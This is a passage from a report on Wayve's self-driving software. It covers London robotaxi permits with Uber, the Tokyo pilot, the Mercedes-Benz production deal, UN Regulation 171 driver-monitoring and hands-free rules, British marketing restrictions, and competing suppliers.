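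2. It will usually need a Vehicle Special Order, an exemption from construction and use rules that a driverless car cannot meet. One rule forbids leaving a vehicle unattended, and the government expects driverless cars to break it, according to its guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*.

3. The government must list the vehicle as self-driving under a 2018 law. If a listed car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

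4. The operator needs the APS permit to carry passengers. It removes the parts of taxi and private-hire law that only a human driver could satisfy.

Officials review the company's safety case, test the vehicle on roads, on tracks and in simulation, and inspect the operation. After launch, the company must report a collision or other safety-relevant event within 24 hours and follow up within 30 days. British officials would then have a much fuller record of the cars' mistakes than Wayve and Uber have published so far, although the public might not see all of it.

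The short permits could slow investment. A fleet owner may need several years of fares to recover the price of a robotaxi, but a 12-month permit doesn't guarantee that the car can keep operating after the first year. The operator can apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires, so it would have to start preparing its application soon after the service opens. Once the full law is in force, permits should last up to five years.

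### Waiting for a permit

The Next Web reported that by early September no operator had completed even the first stage of the APS process in London. No company had announced a permit by early December. It is less clear who has applied. In July the trade body techUK (2026) referred to "pilot applications now under consideration" by TfL but did not name the applicants. techUK may have meant Wayve's private-hire application, which TfL approved less than two weeks later.

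Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, was also vague when asked about approval to run without a safety driver. He said the process was "still playing out", according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), which could mean either an application or talks before one.

The government had promised robotaxi services in London by spring 2026. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL caused the delay by failing to produce the guidelines companies needed. Kersley spoke to current and former TfL insiders and found that technical problems and political conflict at City Hall were also involved.

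TfL still hadn't issued its guidelines in October, when the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, published the findings of its inquiry. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly, 2026) reports that TfL had promised to explain how it would decide whether to consent, but had given no date. A company can build its safety case without the guidelines, but it can't be sure what else TfL will want.

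The London Assembly's transport committee had heard about hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and awkward encounters with emergency services. It also wanted to know what would happen if a passenger fell ill or attacked another passenger. Companies based their safety claims on studies in American cities, and the committee was not convinced that the results would apply to London.

Software cannot solve all of these problems. The committee pointed out that none of the vehicles on trial could take a wheelchair, and that without a driver, nobody would be there to help older or disabled passengers get in. Wayve could train the Mach-E to stop beside a dropped kerb, but adding a ramp would mean modifying the vehicle itself. A van like the one Stellantis is preparing might be easier to adapt.

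The committee does not decide on permits. Its chair, Caroline Russell, said in August that she did not expect TfL to consent to full autonomy yet, and the October report urged the government to give TfL the power to issue the permits. Connick had written in June that there were no plans to do so. The government wants one national safety standard, and he argued that existing licences are poorly suited to driverless cars. For example, hiring a car is no longer different from hiring a taxi when the car can drive the customer to the destination.

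The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets out the permanent system for authorising self-driving vehicles, is due to take full effect in the second half of 2027. Analysts told The New York Times that wider deployment in London might not come until 2027 or even 2028. Kendall declined to give a date.

A private-hire car must have a safety driver however good its software is, so The Next Web argued that the driver's presence reflects "the paperwork rather than the performance". An APS permit would remove this legal barrier, but two others would remain. Wayve has not published evidence that its software could drive London safely alone, and the Mach-E seems to lack the necessary hardware.

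The supervised rides can still help with the application. In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, Khastgir said their "immediate value" was the safety evidence they could generate. He also warned against assuming that technology tested elsewhere was ready for London. Wayve has an advantage there because it has trained on the city's roads since 2018. But with only 15 cars, it will be slow to collect data on rare events.

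### Waymo and Baidu in London

Wayve was the first of the three to carry the public in London. Waymo (2026) announced on 14 April that its cars had begun driving autonomously in the city with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its staff had first driven tens of thousands of miles there manually, partly to build a simulated London for training. Waymo wanted to open a fully driverless service before the end of the year.

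In September it was still testing without passengers. Baidu was running similar early tests with Freenow, a ride-hailing company owned by Lyft.

| | London status at Wayve's launch | Driverless service elsewhere | Route to passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve | Paying passengers, with a safety operator | None | Uber |
| Waymo | Tests with specialists, no passengers | Yes, in the United States | Its own service |
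| Baidu | Early tests, no passengers | Yes, in China | Freenow, and Uber under a separate plan |

Neither Waymo nor Baidu had announced passenger rides in London by early December. No permit has been announced, so Waymo no longer looks able to meet its 2026 target.

Wayve's lead over Waymo in London may be short. Wayve carries passengers there every day and is learning about pick-ups, complaints and blocked streets, while Waymo is still testing without passengers. But Waymo already has the vehicles and remote staff for driverless operation, and The Next Web reported that Waymo's London cars might carry no driver from the start. If TfL publishes its guidelines and the DVSA starts granting permits, Waymo could go straight from testing to a driverless service while Wayve waits for suitable cars.

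A long delay would suit Wayve better. The company could gain another year of experience in London while Nissan finishes the LEAF, and the same rules would also hold Waymo back.

### Nissan's project in Cambridge

Nissan also has a British self-driving project separate from its work for Wayve and Uber. On 29 September it announced that it would lead ADventure, a £3 million research project to bring self-driving cars to Cambridge (Leggett, 2026, *Nissan to lead UK autonomous drive research project*).

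It is unclear whether the ADventure cars will use Wayve's software. Wayve began in Cambridge and Nissan is one of its customers, so a connection would be natural. But Nissan has also led British research with its own technology. In its HumanDrive project, a LEAF drove 230 miles from Cranfield to Sunderland in 2019, mostly by itself, with engineers on board. Unless Nissan names Wayve as the supplier, ADventure should not count as a deployment of the AI Driver in another city.

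The project is probably research rather than a commercial launch, because its £3 million budget would pay for some engineers, a few prototypes and a period of testing, but hardly for a taxi fleet. Nissan's engineers would still gain experience of British roads and of running an automated service, which could help the company judge Wayve's software.

### Tokyo

Wayve and Uber planned to open their second service, in Tokyo, before the end of 2026, using the Nissan LEAF they had announced in March. 财联社 reported in *优步将在东京试点部署Robotaxi 预计2026年底启动* (2026) that on 13 August Uber announced its agreement with Hinomaru Kotsu, the taxi company that will manage the fleet. Hinomaru Kotsu's work includes the depots and charging, according to Holloway's *Uber taps Hinomaru Kotsu to run Tokyo robotaxi pilot fleet* (2026).

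In early September the trial was still due by the end of the year, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026). By early December, with less than four weeks left to meet their target, the companies had not announced a first passenger ride.

Japanese law treats the planned pilot much as British law treats the London service. The person in the driver's seat is legally the driver, even when the software is driving. To carry paying passengers, that person needs the same class of licence as a Japanese taxi driver.

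The companies would need more permissions to remove the driver. Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 services with nobody in the driver's seat. The transport ministry must approve the vehicle's automated system and the conditions in which it may operate. The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, must then permit the service. The operator must also appoint a supervisor, who can monitor the cars from a control room and must respond if something goes wrong.

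Japan has had a standing law for driverless services for more than three years, while Britain is still using a pilot scheme. A missing law would therefore not explain a long delay in removing the operators from Wayve's Tokyo cars. To remove them, Wayve would need to show that the finished LEAF can handle its own failures and that software trained mostly in London has learned enough about Tokyo.

The Tokyo pilot will also have a strong competitor. *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026) reported on 30 October that the two companies planned a driverless taxi service in the country. Waymo would bring its driverless experience, and Toyota is Japan's largest carmaker. Their partnership, like Wayve and Nissan's, combines an outside software developer with a local manufacturer, so that arrangement will not set the LEAF apart.

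### The other ten cities

Wayve and Uber plan to put the AI Driver on Uber's network in 12 markets, CoRRiENTE reported in September. They have announced opening dates only for London and Tokyo. The October project with the French government might eventually lead to a service in France, which also has no launch date.

Uber is moving faster with its other partners. It told The New York Times that it wanted robotaxis in 15 cities by the end of 2026, counting every supplier. Wayve accounted for one when the London service opened and would account for two if Tokyo started on time. In February, Kendall had forecast ten for Wayve.

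## The Mercedes-Benz contract, rules for hands-free cars and rival suppliers, autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after the London launch, Wayve announced a definitive production agreement with Mercedes-Benz, an existing shareholder and the third carmaker to sign with it. The companies aim to put the AI Driver into future cars within two years, by September 2028.

The owner will enter a destination, and the car will drive there on city streets and motorways while the owner supervises. Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's chief technology officer, said the companies were preparing to introduce the system worldwide (Musa, 2026, *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*). Musa counted the agreement as Wayve's third production deal for private cars in nine months. The agreement is the second that Wayve has called definitive, after Nissan's.

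Business Quarter reported that the engineers have already connected the AI Driver to Mercedes's production hardware, its map interfaces and MB.OS, Mercedes's own operating system for its cars. The maps probably supply the route and speed limits, as Mapbox does in Nissan's prototype. Doing this work before signing should reduce the risk of discovering integration problems late.

The companies have not named a model, a first market or a price. Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, noted that they had not given an official automation level either, though a system that a person supervises is Level 2. Lambert also reported that Wayve's latest system includes radar, but Mercedes has not said which sensors its cars will use.

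Wayve's income depends most on which models Mercedes puts the software in. Mercedes sells about 1.8 million cars a year. At a hypothetical licence fee of $500 per car, Wayve would receive $25 million a year if the software were only in a luxury model that sells 50,000 annually. It would receive $300 million a year if a third of all new Mercedes cars had the software.

### A carmaker that already had Nvidia's software

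Mercedes could have sold this kind of car without Wayve. Its CLA saloon runs DRIVE AV, Nvidia's driving software, according to Nvidia's *Mercedes-Benz*. The new S-Class uses the same software, and Nvidia describes both a supervised point-to-point system and a version of the car prepared for Level 4. In China, Mercedes uses software from Momenta. Lambert counted three separate "autonomy stacks", or complete sets of driving software, at the company.

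In November 2026 Mercedes became the first carmaker to win German approval for point-to-point driver assistance that includes city streets, as the Milwaukee Sun reported in *Mercedes gets approval for assisted driving on city streets*. The product, MB.Drive Assist Pro, uses Nvidia's software in Europe, so Wayve's version will probably reach Mercedes showrooms after Nvidia's.

Mercedes also developed Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that lets the driver stop watching the road in limited conditions. According to Popa, the car must be travelling at no more than 95 km/h in the right-hand motorway lane, behind another vehicle, in temperatures above 4°C. Popa and Musa both wrote in September that Mercedes was selling Drive Pilot. Wayve's software should work on many more roads, but it will not let the driver look away.

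Mercedes has not explained why it wants Wayve as well as Nvidia. It might use the two suppliers in different models or regions, or want an alternative when it negotiates with Nvidia. MB.OS should make it easier to run either company's software in similar cars, which helped Wayve win the contract but would also make Wayve easier to replace.

Mercedes is still a valuable customer. Nissan was short of money and behind its own schedule when the company bought Wayve's software, so it may have done so as much out of need as for the software's quality. Mercedes had two working alternatives in its own cars and had tested Wayve's software for several years. Other carmakers will take that comparison seriously, even though the results are private.

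In March 2025 Wayve prepared for a German customer by opening a development centre near Stuttgart, where Mercedes is based. Wayve (2025) said the centre would work on driver-assistance features such as lane changes, which are simpler than driving across a city.

### What Regulation 171 requires

In most of Wayve's markets, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for Level 2 systems that assist continuously with steering and speed. It applies in 61 countries and other contracting parties, according to *UN R171*, a page on the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

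The carmaker, not the software supplier, applies for approval. It has to document the basic design, show how the system meets each requirement, and keep monitoring the cars after it sells them. The approval authority audits the documents and has the car tested on tracks and public roads. Eiichi Akashi's difficulty in seeing inside Wayve's software is therefore a practical problem for Nissan, which has to convince the authority as well as its own engineers.

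Much of the regulation is about the driver. The system must be off each time the car starts, and it can become active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor where the driver is looking. Suppose the owner of a Wayve-equipped Mercedes starts reading a phone at 50 km/h. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the original text from the UN's economic commission for Europe, sets these latest times for the car to react:

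| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Told the driver to look at the road | 69 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the warning more strongly, with a sound or vibration | 111 metres |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately | 181 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begun its response to an unavailable driver, which ends with the car stopped | 250 metres |

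A carmaker can choose to warn sooner, and 250 metres is a long way to travel through a town without the driver watching the road. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Nissan's prototype shows its planned path as a blue arrow on a dashboard display, so a driver who looks at it for too long should get a warning. If the driver repeatedly ignores the warnings until the car has to stop itself, the system must stay off for the rest of the trip.

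The cameras can check where a driver is looking but not whether the driver is paying attention. A driver who is looking ahead but thinking about work would pass the check and might still react too late. The regulation's introduction acknowledges this, and also warns that drivers supervise less carefully as a system gets better. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, makes this its main objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

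This is a serious objection to any L2++ car, including Wayve's. An owner stays alert if the software makes a dangerous mistake once a week, but may stop expecting mistakes long before the first one if it makes one every five years. Better software still reduces the number of dangerous moments, but it also makes the driver a less reliable backup in the ones that remain.

### Hands off, and who decides to overtake

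The original text took effect in September 2024 and did not allow hands-free driving. If the driver let go of the wheel, the car had to ask for hands back on it within five seconds, or within ten if the driver was watching the road. Its paragraphs on hands-free driving were blank, to be filled in later.

They also left blank the detailed rules for lane changes that the system starts itself. An approved system could suggest overtaking a slow lorry, but the driver had to confirm. Two sets of amendments have since relaxed these limits.

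| Version | Takes effect | Hands-free driving | Manoeuvres the car starts itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | September 2024 | No | Detailed rules left blank |
| 01 series | September 2025 | On motorways | On motorways |
| 02 series | Adopted in June 2026; probably in force from early 2027 | On motorways and some similar roads | On all types of road, but with hands on the wheel away from motorways and similar roads |

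The 01 series became binding on 26 September 2025, six months after the UN notified governments, none of which objected (United Nations, 2025). BMW soon became the first carmaker to win German approval for a hands-free system under the regulation (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

Governments adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. At the same session they adopted separate rules for fully autonomous cars, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The 02 series should follow a similar timetable. GlobalAutoRegs also reported a late change that lets countries stop accepting certain approvals, apparently those under older versions, from 1 September 2029.

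The 02 series matters most to Wayve because it covers city driving. A car could pull out round a parked van or turn at a junction without a prompt from the driver, as long as the driver's hands were on the wheel. Stellantis has promised that its Wayve system will drive hands-free from door to door, including on city streets. Stellantis could not sell that version in Europe under the 02 rules as ETSC describes them. This may be one reason it chose North America first, although it also earns much of its money there.

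The amendments also strengthen driver monitoring and require carmakers to have a safety management system and report serious crashes to the authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). If Mercedes has to report crashes involving the AI Driver, it will need Wayve's help to explain them.

Some governments were uneasy about the pace. Norway's representative worried that cars would come too close to automated driving if they could start manoeuvres themselves while the driver's hands were off the wheel. China's asked whether anyone had checked that the earlier versions of the rules were safe before extending them. The chair of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to repair safety problems. This did not address China's request for evidence, and the working party then invited governments to send safety data.

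The phrase "highway-like road" caused another dispute. The regulation defines a highway as a road that excludes pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Many fast main roads don't fully meet that definition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China objected that the new category did not fit its own road classification, and Norway asked what safety benefit it would bring. The definition could affect whether a buyer can drive hands-free on half of a daily commute.

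### Four places to sell the same car

| | Who checks the system before sale | What an L2++ car can do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority | Hands off on motorways; under the 02 series, city manoeuvres with hands on |
| Britain | The national approval authority | Hands off on motorways; city rules likely to follow the UN regulation |
| Japan | The transport ministry | Hands off on motorways; Japan belongs to the same UN agreement |
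| United States | Nobody; the carmaker certifies that the car meets federal standards | Hands off in cities as well, subject to recalls and state law |

An American launch is quicker but carries more risk afterwards, so Wayve will probably face its closest scrutiny after launch there and before launch in Europe. Stellantis does not need regulatory approval for the AI Driver before selling cars with it in America. But manufacturers must report crashes involving driver assistance to the federal safety agency, which can order a recall. ETSC argues that the EU is "driving blind" by comparison because it has no central body to collect and investigate such crashes.

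EU member states could vote as early as 15 December on Tesla's supervised driving system, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). A yes vote would let Tesla sell city driving assistance in much of Europe before any carmaker sells Wayve's system there. It would also give authorities practice in assessing an end-to-end network, which could help Nissan and Mercedes later.

Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, expects the UN rules to shape what such systems can do in Britain. Ford has offered hands-free motorway driving there since 2023 on the Mustang Mach-E, the model that Wayve uses for its London robotaxis.

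The first private cars with Wayve's software will go on sale in Japan. Nissan has sold cars with hands-free motorway driving there since 2019, but its system for city streets is new. If Japan applies the 02 rules as written, Elgrand drivers will have to hold the wheel on city streets but can let go on expressways. Nissan has not said which version of the regulation it will use for approval. The new rules on speed-limit assistance might also affect Nissan's plan to let owners exceed the limit by up to 10 mph.

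### What an advert may promise in Britain

In July 2026 the British government laid rules before Parliament on how companies may describe hands-free cars. From 7 January 2027, companies may use certain terms in marketing to British end users only if the government has listed or authorised the vehicle as self-driving. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' guide *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) gives the protected terms as "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving", and their grammatical variants.

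A carmaker can still use "autonomous" for a single feature, such as emergency braking, if it does not suggest that the whole car drives itself. A separate offence covers any business communication, with or without the listed words, that is likely to mislead people into thinking an unapproved car can safely and legally drive itself.

If Mercedes advertised a car running Wayve's software with the slogan "It drives itself across London", it would be using a protected term. "Sit back and let the car deal with London" contains no protected term but could still be an offence, because it implies that the driver can stop paying attention. "Helps you drive across London, while you watch the road" should be safe.

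The rules matter for an L2++ car because a buyer who has watched it handle a roundabout, a bus lane and a cyclist may reasonably wonder why anyone needs to supervise it. The name "AI Driver" is not on the list, but a carmaker that printed it in a British brochure would have to make clear that the legal driver is a person. Tetsuya Iijima's description of Nissan's prototype as "Level 4 capable" would be risky in an advert.

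The London robotaxis carry passengers as ordinary private-hire cars and are not listed as self-driving. If Uber's passengers count as end users, Uber and Wayve may have to stop marketing the rides as "autonomous" in January.

Tesla has already renamed Full Self-Driving as Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, called the old name "misleading", Salisbury reported. This should help Wayve's customers slightly, because carmakers that honestly describe their cars as supervised find it hard to compete with a rival whose product name promises full self-driving.

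### Who else a carmaker could call

A carmaker that wants an L2++ system has several alternatives to Wayve, and most of them already have software in customers' cars.

| Company | Cars already on the road | Named customers | Sensors | Route to Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve | None; Nissan's first are due in fiscal 2027 | Nissan, Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz | The carmaker chooses; Nissan's prototype has cameras, radar and lidar | Nissan's LEAF and Stellantis's L4-Ready vehicles, on Uber's network |
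| Nvidia | Mercedes CLA | Mercedes-Benz | Cameras and radar on the CLA; lidar as well in the Level 4 design | Hyperion vehicles; Uber expects to work with Nvidia in 28 cities by 2028 |
| Mobileye | City-capable systems in Zeekr cars; simpler assistance in well over 100 million cars | Zeekr, Polestar, Volkswagen Group | 11 cameras for its supervised system; radar and lidar for driverless cars | Volkswagen's ID. Buzz robotaxi |
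| Momenta | Many models in China | Mercedes-Benz in China, Toyota, General Motors, SAIC | Cameras and radar, with lidar on some models | Robotaxis with Uber, starting in Munich |
| Qualcomm | BMW iX3 | BMW, Stellantis | Cameras and radar | Sells chips and software that carmakers can extend |
| Tesla | About 1.1 million paying users at the end of 2025 | None; it sells only in its own cars | Cameras | Its own robotaxis, with 10 million autonomous miles by December 2026 |

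These companies sell different things. Nvidia's software runs on Nvidia's computers, so it suits a carmaker that has already chosen them. Mobileye usually supplies the chip and software together, so the carmaker has less to integrate but also less freedom to change. Qualcomm developed its package with BMW and has an advantage with any company that already buys its chips. Wayve wants its software to run on all of these computers.

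Mobileye and Nvidia also address Akashi's concern differently. Mobileye combines learned perception with a published set of mathematical rules for safe distances and right of way. Nvidia uses what it calls a "dual-stack safety architecture" in the CLA, with conventional software alongside the learned driver. A cautious carmaker may prefer such a system because it is easier to explain to an approval authority.

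Momenta, whose business most resembles Wayve's, has far more production experience. But it is Chinese, and the United States has restricted Chinese software in connected and automated cars, which makes Momenta harder to choose for carmakers that want one supplier worldwide. The market could divide by region as a result, with carmakers doing as Mercedes does and using Momenta in China and other suppliers elsewhere.

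Tesla would have to change its business to compete with Wayve for licensing contracts, but it can still win buyers from the carmakers Wayve supplies. A family choosing between a Tesla and a Nissan will compare what the two cars do on the test drive. This competition helps Wayve by giving every other carmaker a reason to buy good software quickly, but it hurts Wayve if buyers choose a Tesla before Nissan has a comparable system on sale.

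### How late is Wayve?

Business Chief's *What Wayve’s $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders* reported that consumers would be able to buy cars with the AI Driver from 2027. Nissan's target is set by fiscal year, so it could launch as late as March 2028 and still meet it. By then the BMW iX3 will have been on sale for about two years, and Mercedes will have had a long time to learn from the CLA. *2027 will be the UK’s year of the self-driving car* (McNamara, 2026) described BMW and Renault as in a race with Chinese carmakers, which forecasters expect to flood Europe's L2++ market.

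The way carmakers buy technology makes the delay worse. They typically choose a model's computer and main sensors a few years before it goes on sale, then build the model for six or seven years. A supplier that wins the contract for a car launching in 2027 could keep that business until 2033. If a carmaker waits to see how the Elgrand performs before it trusts Wayve, the next model it can offer Wayve may not launch until 2030 or 2031.

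The other suppliers have dealt with problems that Wayve has not yet had to handle at scale, such as worn sensors, badly repaired bumpers, customers who cover the driver-monitoring camera, and updates that annoy 50,000 people at once. A supplier's cost per car also falls as it fits the same system to more models. By 2028 competitors may be able to offer city driving for much less than they charge now, and Wayve would have to match those prices while its own volumes were still small.

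The first argument for Wayve is that carmakers are still signing with it. Stellantis had aiMotive, Qualcomm and Nvidia available, and Mercedes had Nvidia and Momenta. Both knew when Wayve's first cars were due and chose Wayve anyway. Mercedes is the more convincing example because its contract is definitive.

In Europe, the rules have also delayed everyone. The 02 series will probably take effect only about a year before the first Wayve cars arrive, and Mercedes received Germany's first approval for city streets only in November 2026. Wayve is years behind in China and well behind Tesla in America, but few European drivers have used such a system in town. Carmakers that sell mostly in Europe have not yet had to choose a supplier for one.

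Wayve can also adapt quickly. Nissan's project reached press rides in less than two years, and Stellantis had a prototype in under two months. A carmaker might also prefer Wayve for its independence, since it does not sell cars as Tesla does, need its own chips as Mobileye does, or carry Momenta's political risk. Nvidia and Qualcomm are the closest alternatives, but each has a reason to steer the carmaker towards its own computers.

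These advantages will help Wayve win contracts, but it still has to show that it can deliver on one. Mercedes will be unusually well placed to judge, because it can compare Wayve's software with Nvidia's in its own cars. If Mercedes then gives Wayve a high-volume model, the late start will look much less important. If it limits Wayve to one expensive model in a few countries, Wayve will have a famous customer but earn little licence income from it.
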